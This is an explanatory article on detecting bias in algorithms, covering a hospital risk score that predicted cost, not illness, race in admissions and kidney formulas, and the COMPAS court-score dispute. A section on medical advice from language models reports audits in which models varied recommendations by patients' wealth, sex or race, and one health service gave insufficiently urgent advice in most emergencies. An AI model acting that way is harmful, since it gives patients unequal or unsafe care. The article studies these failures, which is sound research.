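The terms on the right cancel until only D(t) remains, so the equation always holds. It is useful because each term has a different cause. Here is an invented case in which a firm's scores favour men by 12 points:

| What is measured | Gap between men and women | Added at this step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| True productivity, f | 2 | 2 | Disadvantage outside the decision |
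| First-year sales, g | 8 | 6 | Choice of outcome |
| Ideal prediction from the available facts, h | 11 | 3 | Choice of inputs |
| Actual score, t | 12 | 1 | Training procedure |

The choice of inputs could add 3 points if the firm recorded which school people attended but not how well they did there. Women who did well at weak schools would then look no better than their classmates. The training procedure could add another point if the trainer had few examples of women because the firm had hired few before. If a step reduces the gap, its number is negative.

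In practice, f is hard to measure because firms have no record of true productivity. Without one, an investigator can see that first-year sales favour men by 8 points but can't tell how much of that gap comes from choosing sales as the label. Researchers studying the hospital algorithm could isolate the effect of the label because they had data on patients' illnesses as well as their costs.

*An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar breakdown to choose a remedy. Better data or a better label can reduce the errors that developers introduce, while a difference that existed before the decision requires a change elsewhere, such as in schools.

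### Why a model may need to know race

Designers who choose a model's inputs also decide whether it may use race. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a college that reads recommendation letters from teachers who underrate students of one race. They argue that a model can correct for this only if it knows each applicant's race.

Suppose, for example, that a college scores recommendation letters from 0 to 10. Groups A and B each have 50 strong applicants, who will average 3.6 at college, and 50 weaker ones, who will average 3.2. Teachers' letters for students in group B score two points lower than their letters for equally good students in group A. The college trains its models on past students who followed the same pattern.

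| Applicants | Letter score | True college average | Prediction without race | Prediction with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 strong, group A | 8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 50 weaker, group A | 6 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 50 strong, group B | 6 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 50 weaker, group B | 4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Without race, the model can't distinguish weaker students in group A from strong students in group B, because both have letters scoring 6. It predicts 3.4 for both, the average of their results. If the college has 100 places, it first admits the 50 strong students from group A and then draws lots among the 100 applicants who tied. On average, it admits 75 people from group A and 25 from group B, and the class averages 3.5. With the model that uses race, the college admits all the strong students, 50 from each group, and the class averages 3.6.

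The correction works because the college grades, which are the label the model predicts, are fair. Knowing race helps the model correct for biased inputs, such as the letters, but not for a biased label. If professors also marked group B down by 0.4, strong students in group B would have recorded averages of 3.2, the same as weaker students in group A. The model that used race would rank the two equally, and the college would again admit 75 people from group A and 25 from group B.

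Kleinberg and colleagues also report a test on real data from a national survey that followed American pupils from eighth grade in 1988. They used 4,274 white and 469 black students who had attended four-year colleges, and simulated a college that admitted the top half. The college could rank black and white applicants separately and choose how far down each list to go. The researchers compared classes in which 14 per cent of the students admitted would have a college grade average below 2.75. Such a class was 7 per cent black with a model that ignored race, 19 per cent with one that used race, and 11 per cent with one that adjusted the school records so that both groups had the same averages.

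The model that used race did better because measures such as test scores predicted college results differently for black and white students. The sample of black students is small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. American colleges also have few legal ways to use such a model, since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

### Predictions from an unequal past

In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that the problem lies in prediction itself. Any prediction uses the past to guess the future, so in a racially unequal society it will project that inequality forward. In the table of gaps above, her objection applies to the 2-point gap that remains even when the firm's choices are faultless. An investigator could therefore clear the firm of discrimination even though women would still get lower scores.

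Rambachan and colleagues dispute the idea of "bias in, bias out", arguing that biased decisions don't always produce a model with the same bias. Suppose 100 black and 100 white defendants have identical files. In court, a judge can tell which half of each group has a 10 per cent chance of missing trial and which half has a 30 per cent chance. The judge releases all the white defendants but only the safer black ones. Of those released, 20 of the 100 white defendants would then miss trial, against 5 of the 50 black defendants. A model trained on the records of those released, with race as an input, would rate black defendants as half as risky as white ones with the same file, and so favour the group the judge treated worse.

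However, this depends on how the biased person made the choices. Kleinberg and colleagues give the opposite example of a manager who feels threatened by competent women and hires only women who interview badly. The firm's records will then make women look less able than they are. An auditor therefore has to know how managers chose people in the past, which again requires uncovering hidden human motives. Even perfectly accurate records wouldn't remove the disadvantage that Mayson describes.

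Mayson doesn't recommend going back to human judgement, because people also predict from the past. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that a well-built algorithm will reflect real differences between groups. They treat correcting those differences as a separate task from finding discrimination in the algorithm.

In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), Pauline Kim, another legal scholar, argues that technical tools at the design stage can't guarantee a fair result on their own, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. She wants audits of the results as well. Kleinberg and colleagues also want to test outputs, but their equation covers only the scores, and a recruiter can still pass over women whom the screener rated highly. The researchers note that good records would show every case in which a person overruled the algorithm, though not the person's motive.

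### Machine learning applied to judges and property deeds

Researchers have also used machine learning to find bias in decisions that people made without an algorithm. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) studies judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail. By law, judges should base this decision on risk. A model trained to predict the judges' decisions using only the pixels of the defendant's police photograph accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in detention. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants the model rated most likely to be detained and the quarter it rated least likely, but by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

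Age, gender, race, skin colour and traits that psychologists had already studied, such as attractiveness, together accounted for only 22.3 per cent of the variation in the model's predictions. To find out what else the model was using, the researchers altered photographs to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention while changing as little else as possible. They showed the resulting pairs to online participants, who guessed which face had the higher prediction. The participants' accuracy was only slightly better than chance at first but reached nearly 70 per cent with practice, and many of them cited how well-groomed the person looked. When the researchers held grooming constant and repeated the process, participants named a second feature, a heavy or wide face.

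Judges were more likely to release defendants who were well-groomed or heavy-faced. The most well-groomed quarter of defendants were detained 5.5 percentage points less often than the least well-groomed quarter, and the most heavy-faced quarter 7 points less often than the least heavy-faced. These patterns were new even to staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society. In a separate experiment with randomly altered photographs, participants acting as judges also favoured defendants with these features. This supports a causal explanation, but the participants weren't real judges, and Ludwig and Mullainathan don't claim to have proved the cause.

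The study exposes a bias that nobody had thought to test for. But it doesn't solve the problem in *McCleskey*, because it can't show that a particular judge jailed a particular person for looking untidy.

In property deeds, the discrimination is written down but hard to find among millions of pages. Racial covenants are clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a home. The Supreme Court made them unenforceable in 1948, but they remain in old deeds. A 2021 California law requires counties to find and redact them. Santa Clara County has more than 24 million deed documents. Stanford researchers worked with the county to fine-tune an open language model, Mistral 7B, to recognise the clauses.

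A keyword search flags many harmless documents, since "white" may be a surname. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (2025) reports that the false positive rate, the share of documents without a covenant that a search wrongly flags, was 28.9 per cent for keywords and 0 for the fine-tuned model. The county kept legal review of each redaction and used the model to reduce the searching. People already knew that covenants existed, but the results let the researchers study how covenants spread and estimate that one in four properties in the county had one by 1950.

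### Storage and access

Both studies relied on government records, but the detection proposal often requires access to a company's own files. Kleinberg and colleagues say the benefits will come only if the law requires companies to store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and to let investigators examine and experiment with it. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

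Storage is hardest for systems that retrain constantly, such as web search and online advertising, because their operators might not keep the data needed to reconstruct an earlier version. The researchers think the cost could be reasonable, and point out that after the 2008 financial crisis American law required firms to record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market. The EU's AI Act also requires record-keeping for some systems. But Mullainathan observes that someone who wanted to discriminate could avoid a storage rule by not using an algorithm.

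Secrecy is a further obstacle, because government agencies often buy algorithms from private companies that don't want to reveal how their products work. Rambachan and colleagues use a simple economic model of regulation to show that if firms must reveal their full training data and procedure, a regulator who cares about equality does best to let them use any characteristic that helps prediction. That result doesn't apply to firms that keep their methods secret.

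Outsiders have seldom had the access that the argument needs. In 2019 Mullainathan called it "very rare" to study an algorithm from the inside, as his team had done with the hospital software. Researchers usually have to send in test cases and compare the outputs. This can reveal a disparity, but not which label the developers chose or what the training data contained, so researchers can't fully determine what caused it. Open models such as OLMo are an exception, but a firm that trains one further on its own personnel files can keep those files private.

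## A hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals use software to choose which patients get extra help with long-term illness. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan showed that one widely used product gave Black patients the same risk scores as white patients who were noticeably healthier. The researchers had inside access, so they could trace the gap to one decision by the developers, who had trained the software to predict what a patient would cost on the assumption that the most expensive patients most need help.

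### Who got extra care

The software selects people for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals try to give them to the people who will benefit most. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools like this to about 200 million Americans a year.

At the large academic hospital in the study, the software scored each patient once a year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider it. Obermeyer and colleagues had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all insured.

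They compared Black and white patients with the same score. If the score measures how much care people need, the two groups should be equally ill:

average illness of Black patients with score R = average illness of white patients with score R

Statisticians call this property calibration, and the scores lacked it. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Earlier research suggests that the difference in blood sugar alone would correspond to a 30 per cent difference in death rates.

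To estimate how many places this gap affected, the team simulated a selection without it. They compared the white patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the next pair was equally ill. The Black share of patients put forward automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Black patients made up only about 12 per cent of the sample, so even the original software selected them at a higher rate than white patients. An auditor who compared only selection rates might have concluded that the software favoured Black patients. Detecting the bias also required data on how ill the patients were.

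### How an accurate prediction produced the gap

The software used one year's insurance claims, including each person's age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict total medical spending in the following year. Its developers had deliberately left out race. It predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients, so anyone who checked its predictions against actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients with the median score, costs the following year averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. Among those with scores in the top 5 per cent, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

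Cost was a poor measure of illness because equally ill people did not cost the same. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Hospitals and insurers spent less on surgery and specialists for them, but more on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as poor transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, doctors' prejudices and patients' distrust of medicine. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

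Here is an invented example of two patients who are equally ill:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of specialists, tests and planned treatment | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Total cost | $12,000 | $7,000 |

Patient A lives near a clinic and sees specialists regularly. Patient B can't easily take time off work, puts off appointments and twice ends up in the emergency department. Based on this year's costs, the software predicts that next year A will cost about $12,000 and B about $7,000. If the cut-off is $10,000, A gets a nurse and B doesn't. Both predictions turn out to be right. If Black patients are more often in B's position, the software will pass over more of them, even without data on race.

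The software therefore hid a bias that was already in the spending records. Past undertreatment lowered a patient's score, and a doctor would take the low score to mean that the patient was fairly healthy.

### What other labels would have done

Changing the label changes the choice, even when the records stay the same. A model that predicts emergency and hospital costs would pick B, and one that counts chronic conditions would rank the two patients equally.

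Obermeyer and colleagues tried this on the real data. They trained three new models in the same way, all without race, and changed only the label. The labels were total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They then looked at the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
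|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, but none did badly on the others. The patients selected by the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for nearly as much avoidable cost as those selected by the model trained on total cost, and the share who were Black was almost twice as large. A developer who compared only the models' accuracy would have seen little reason to prefer one training outcome to another.

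The 26.7 per cent is still well below the simulation's 46.5 per cent. This is probably partly because the simulation swapped patients according to the illnesses they turned out to have, while a model has to predict those illnesses from the previous year's data. The lower figure is a better guide to what the hospital could have achieved by changing the label.

Predicting cost made some sense, because insurance claims record it precisely and these programmes exist partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost. But the programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital concerned only with its budget would have had good reason to predict avoidable cost instead.

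Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with the same scores, the share would have been 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect earlier undertreatment.

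### The manufacturer's response

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated it on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same bias. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 per cent. When the paper appeared, the researchers were working unpaid with the company on a version for general use.

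The replication largely answers the objection that the findings came from a single hospital. It doesn't show whether other companies' products have the same fault, though any that use cost as a stand-in for need could.

The discovery depended on hospital data that included the software's inputs, label and scores, as well as the patients' later medical records. With only the scores, the researchers could have compared selection rates, which seemed to favour Black patients. Claims data without laboratory results would have given them a much weaker measure of illness. They also had not signed a confidentiality agreement that limited what they could publish. The patient records are private, so the team released its code with an artificial dataset that imitates them.

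Other fields have similar labels. Police forces that want to predict crime usually have records of arrests, which also depend on where officers patrol.

### Knee pain that the standard grade missed

A different label can also reveal a bias in human judgement. In 2021 Obermeyer, Mullainathan and three other researchers published a study of knee osteoarthritis, a disease in which the joint wears down. Black patients report more knee pain than white patients, even when doctors grade their X-rays as equally bad. Researchers had tended to attribute the extra pain to causes outside the knee, such as stress. The team considered another explanation, that the grade doesn't measure all of the damage. Doctors commonly use the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a scale from 0 to 4 developed decades ago in white British populations.

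A model trained to reproduce the doctors' grades would have learned to miss the same things. The researchers instead used each patient's report of pain in that knee as the main label. The model's only input was the X-ray, so it had to learn which features of the image were associated with pain, whether or not doctors had a name for them. The team trained it on images from 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others.

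Among the test patients, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Comparing only knees with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9 per cent of it. Comparing knees with the same score from the model reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the model accounted for 43 per cent. The model also accounted for more of the gaps by income (32 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the grade) and education (30 per cent, compared with 8 per cent).

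The researchers tested whether the model was simply recognising patients' race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. Within each racial group, its scores still predicted pain better than the standard grade did. The mix of patients in the training data also mattered. With no Black patients in training, the model accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the standard grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for models trained on equally large but diverse sets.

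These results could affect who gets surgery, because doctors are more likely to replace a knee that looks badly damaged. If severe pain and a severe X-ray score made someone a candidate, 11 per cent of Black patients' knees would qualify under the standard grade and 22 per cent under the model's. This simulation doesn't show that the extra patients would benefit from surgery. The researchers couldn't determine which features of the knee the model was using. The model explained only 16 per cent of the variation in pain, compared with 10 per cent for the standard grade, so it is a poor guide to how much any one person hurts. It is more useful as evidence that doctors had been blaming patients' life circumstances for some pain that came from their knees.

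### Removing race from kidney formulas

Doctors have also had to decide whether a formula should use race at all. They judge kidney disease by the glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, which is how fast the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood that healthy kidneys remove. Researchers had observed that people of African ancestry have higher creatinine levels on average, so a standard formula from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

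That correction could delay a transplant. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that patients in the United States can start building up waiting time for a kidney once their GFR falls below 20. Suppose the formula gives a white patient and a Black patient the same estimate of 18 before any correction. The white patient qualifies, but the Black patient's estimate becomes 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, so she has to wait until her kidneys get worse.

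According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, two American kidney organisations set up a task force in 2020 that considered 26 ways of estimating GFR, a measure of kidney function. The task force recommended a formula without race in 2021, and the national transplant network made race-free estimates compulsory in July 2022.

*New creatinine- and cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR without race* (2021) describes how the developers refitted the formula to data from 8,254 people rather than just deleting the multiplier. HealthDay's *Studies Evaluate Accuracy of eGFR Equations That Omit Race* reports that the old formula overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 in others. The new one still makes errors, underestimating kidney function in Black patients and overestimating it in everyone else. Doctors therefore diagnose kidney disease in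 more Black people, and earlier, but may miss some cases in other patients.

*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* objects that a race-free estimate of 75 now corresponds to very different measured kidney function in Black and non-Black patients. The hospital software failed the same test, because its scores did not mean the same thing for both groups, and the old kidney formula was better by that standard. The European federation of laboratory medicine also opposes the change. Some worried that lower estimates would make Black patients lose access to medicines prescribed according to kidney function. This seems not to have happened much with diabetes drugs. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* examined 300 Black patients and found a minimal effect on dosing and eligibility.

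Supporters of the change reply that "Black or not" is too crude a category for a medical formula because it ignores differences in ancestry and gives no clear answer for people with parents of different races. The label is sound in this case, since researchers can measure filtration directly. The dispute is over which errors matter more. A missed transplant referral harms a patient differently from an unnecessary diagnosis, and measuring the formula's accuracy can't settle how to weigh the two.

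Including race in the formula had partly made up for what creatinine fails to measure, so a better measurement makes the choice easier. Formulas that leave out race are more accurate when they use both creatinine and cystatin C, another substance in the blood, than when they use either alone, and the gap between the groups is smaller.

### Medical advice from language models

The question arises differently with language models, because nobody trained them to predict one particular medical outcome. Researchers usually test them by changing only the patient's race, sex or income and comparing the answers. The hospital software would have passed such a test on race, since it never received that information. A model that passes doesn't react to the patient's identity, but it may still treat people unfairly when their records already differ because of unequal care.

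Tests of older models often found bias. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reviews work in which GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted death for 56.54 per cent of white patients and up to 62.25 per cent of Black patients. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 also projected higher costs and longer hospital stays for white patients, which resembles the spending pattern that biased the hospital software.

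The largest test from 2025 used nine models and 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's background. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as rich, and more often recommended no further tests for patients described as poor. Some models also recommended mental health assessments based on the patient's background rather than medical reasons. The answers of three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, also varied with the patient's background. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports that Qwen estimated women needed less pain medication than men.

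The 2026 results on race and sex are more reassuring. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined OpenAI's consumer health service, launched that January, and found no significant effect of either, though its 960 responses were too few to rule out differences large enough to matter to patients. It also found that the service gave insufficiently urgent advice in 52 per cent of emergencies. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* used 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, enough to detect effects that may be too small to matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave women a better outlook than men by 0.043 points on a five-point scale, while GPT-5.4 showed no difference by sex.

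Pain treatment is a harder test, since American doctors have a long record of undertreating Black patients' pain. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in November, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, an open model released the month before. They used 56 written cases, stating the patient's race and sex in some versions and implying race only through a name in others, in case the models had learned to be careful around explicit labels.

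The researchers also measured how often a model's answer changed by chance when the case stayed the same. Ministral 3 14B changed its decision on strong opioids in 16 per cent of pairs when they submitted the identical case twice, and in 19 per cent when they changed the patient's name to one from another group. Without the first figure, the second would look like strong evidence of bias. Many earlier audits reported only the second kind of figure, so some of the bias they found may have been random variation.

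Of the 1,386 comparisons between patient groups in the main study, none remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Six were significant when the researchers corrected within each model separately, and in all six the model rated a Black patient's pain higher than a white man's or offered the Black patient opioids more often. Differences in pain ratings were tiny, at most 0.17 points out of 10 on the 50 cases written by a clinician. The opioid results are less certain, because gaps of up to about 16 percentage points remain possible on those cases.

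The commercial models in this test were small and inexpensive, so the test provides little evidence about the most capable systems. Its cases were also tidier than real medical records. In a pilot, the researchers included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied that number every time. If a nurse had written down a lower number for a Black patient, those models would have repeated it.

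The choice of model affected the recommendations far more than the patient's race or sex did. Given the same 50 cases about a white man, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high opioid dose in 6 per cent of responses, and Llama 3.2 3B did so in 93 per cent.

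## Court risk scores and arrest records

Courts face a problem like that of the hospital that had records of cost but not of need. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know whether that person will commit a crime, but the records show only whom the police arrested. Many American courts use risk scores built on those records. In 2016 journalists reported that one widely used product, COMPAS, was biased against Black defendants. Its maker denied this, and each side had supporting figures. Researchers then proved that no realistic score could meet both sides' standards of fairness.

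### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The company Northpointe designed it to score defendants from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire and other information that does not include race. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

A 2013 review of 19 risk assessment tools found that most had been tested in only one or two American studies, often by their developers. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how reporters at the news organisation used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores to later criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted defendants as recidivists, or reoffenders, if they were arrested again within two years, and combined the medium and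 high scores into one "higher risk" category.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica's case rested on two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the score had rated higher risk. It was 45 per cent for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 per cent for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the score had rated low risk. It was 28 per cent for Black defendants and 48 per cent for white defendants. COMPAS therefore tended to overstate the risk of Black defendants and understate the risk of white defendants.

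Northpointe replied with a different measure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of people rated higher risk who were arrested again. By this measure the groups were similar, at 63 per cent for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59 per cent for white defendants (505 of 854). Other critics of ProPublica tested calibration, which the hospital software lacked. Here it means that people with the same score have the same chance of a new arrest, whichever group they belong to. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, confirmed that COMPAS roughly met this standard. For example, among defendants who scored 7, 60 per cent of white defendants and 61 per cent of Black defendants were arrested again.

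In a response to Northpointe, ProPublica argued that the company's measure suited its customers, mainly judges, who want to know how far they can trust a high score. Defendants have more reason to care about the false positive rate, because they can lose their freedom over a wrong score.

Some critics said that ProPublica should have set the cut-off for higher risk at 7 instead of 4. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that error rates for Black and white defendants still differed at the higher cut-off, and also differed among people facing only minor charges. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge narrowed the gap, but among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk rating were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

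ProPublica also mistakenly kept some recidivists in its data whom it should have left out under its own two-year limit. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, calculated that this inflated the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake changed the predictive values but had little effect on the error rates, because each error rate is calculated within one group, either people who had a new arrest or people who didn't, and doesn't depend on how many of each are in the data.

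### Why the error rates differed

In ProPublica's data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants had a new arrest. Chouldechova showed that this difference in base rates, combined with similar predictive values for the two groups, was enough to make their error rates differ.

Take a group of N people in which a share p, the base rate, will have a new arrest. Write FNR for the false negative rate, FPR for the false positive rate and PPV for the positive predictive value. The score correctly rates this many people as higher risk:

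true positives = N × p × (1 − FNR)

If 60 per cent of higher-risk ratings are right, there are 40 wrong ratings for every 60 right ones. In general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ratings for each right one, so:

false positives = N × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the N × (1 − p) people who will have no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

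Suppose a risk score has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people will have a new arrest. The score rates 325 of them as higher-risk, along with 217 of the other 500, which is a false positive rate of 0.43. In the second group, 400 people will have a new arrest. The score rates 260 of them as higher-risk, along with 173 of the other 600, which is a false positive rate of 0.29. A higher-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, and the score misses the same share of future arrests, but people who will not have a new arrest are about one and a half times as likely to be rated higher-risk if they are in the first group.

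A designer can remove this gap only by creating another. The table keeps the second group's results fixed and shows how each choice would affect the first group.

| | PPV | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second group (base rate 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| First group (base rate 0.5), equal PPV and FNR | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| First group, equal PPV and FPR | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| First group, equal FNR and FPR | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

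The choice in the third row protects innocent people in the first group but misses more than half of the future arrests there. Chouldechova calculated that in Broward County this choice would have raised the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28 to about 70 per cent. In the last row, both groups have the same error rates, but a higher-risk rating means a 69 per cent chance of a new arrest in one group and 60 per cent in the other. A court could come close to this result by setting a different cut-off for each group, which Chouldechova considers preferable in at least some cases.

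### A theorem about scores

Chouldechova's equation covers decisions with a cut-off, but courts often see the score itself. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that give each person's probability of a new arrest. They set three conditions:

- Within each group, the scores are calibrated, so that 30 per cent of the people who score 0.3 have a new arrest.
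- People who will have a new arrest get the same average score in both groups.
- People who will not have a new arrest get the same average score in both groups.

Under the theorem, a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every case perfectly.

Simple arithmetic shows why. Let a be the average score of people who will have a new arrest, and b the average score of everyone else. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group must equal its base rate:

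p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, a group with a base rate of 0.5 has an average score of 0.5, as calibration requires. A group with a base rate of 0.4 would have an average score of 0.48, which is too high. For any given a and b, only one base rate fits, unless the score is perfect. In that case a is 1 and b is 0, and every base rate fits.

Meeting the conditions approximately doesn't avoid the problem unless the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. COMPAS's predictions are far from perfect. In ProPublica's analysis, its risk categories ranked random pairs of defendants correctly only about 64 per cent of the time.

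The theorem applies to scores from any source, so going back to human judgement wouldn't remove the conflict. It would only make the conflict harder to measure, since judges seldom write down a probability for each defendant.

### Which inequality to accept

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that courts should treat people with the same risk alike, by choosing one cut-off and detaining anyone above it, regardless of race. They show that this rule prevents as much violent crime as possible for a given number of people in jail. Equalizing false positive rates across races would generally require a separate cut-off for each race, and American courts apply their strictest constitutional test to such racial classifications.

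The researchers used 3,377 defendants from ProPublica's data to estimate how equal error rates would affect violent crime. They trained their own model to predict arrests for violent crime and assumed that the court would detain 30 per cent of defendants. Released defendants would have committed an estimated 7 per cent more violent crime if the court had equalised false positive rates across races than if it had used a single cut-off. Of the people detained under equal rates, 14 per cent would have been released under the single cut-off. The increase in violent crime would have been 9 per cent if the court had detained the same share of each race.

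The single cut-off also harms people, mostly Black defendants. In the same data, it would have detained 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white ones. Among people with no later arrest for violent crime, the figures were 32 and 14 per cent.

Chouldechova calculates how such gaps affect punishment. If a higher-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, Black defendants who would have had no new arrest serve longer on average than white defendants who would have had none. The difference is 12 months multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, that is 12 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about 2.6 months. The main argument for equal error rates is that defendants who won't reoffend have done nothing to deserve this extra time.

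That argument depends on how courts use the score. Some agencies use high scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, so a false positive may give someone that help and a false negative may deny it. Judges may also ignore the score. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) describes a study of Virginia, where judges at first changed their sentences in response to risk scores but later relied on the scores less.

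Calibration alone is also a weak safeguard against deliberate bias. In an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 20 per cent of both Black and white defendants would reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a risk of at least 30 per cent. A dishonest designer uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, but ignores prior arrests for white defendants, who all score 20. The scores are calibrated, since people who score 20 reoffend 20 per cent of the time whatever their race. Yet the court detains the Black defendants who score 40 and no white defendants. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had done this on purpose, but careless design could have the same effect. They recommend inspecting the algorithm as well as its results.

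A court can reduce the harm without settling which standard is right. Better data would lower the error rates, and a higher cut-off would put fewer people in jail by mistake. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also suggest supervising risky defendants in the community, which makes each mistake less harmful.

### Arrest is not crime

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute treated a new arrest as a new crime. The 51 and 39 per cent base rates therefore reflect police actions as well as defendants' behaviour.

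Suppose 40 of 100 people in each of two groups commit a new crime, and police arrest 20 of them in group A and 30 in group B. The recorded base rates are 20 and 30 per cent, although the real rates are equal. A score calibrated to arrests will rate group B as riskier. An auditor who tests it against the same arrest records will find that it works equally well for both groups. The test would count 20 offenders in group A and 10 in group B as law-abiding because police never caught them.

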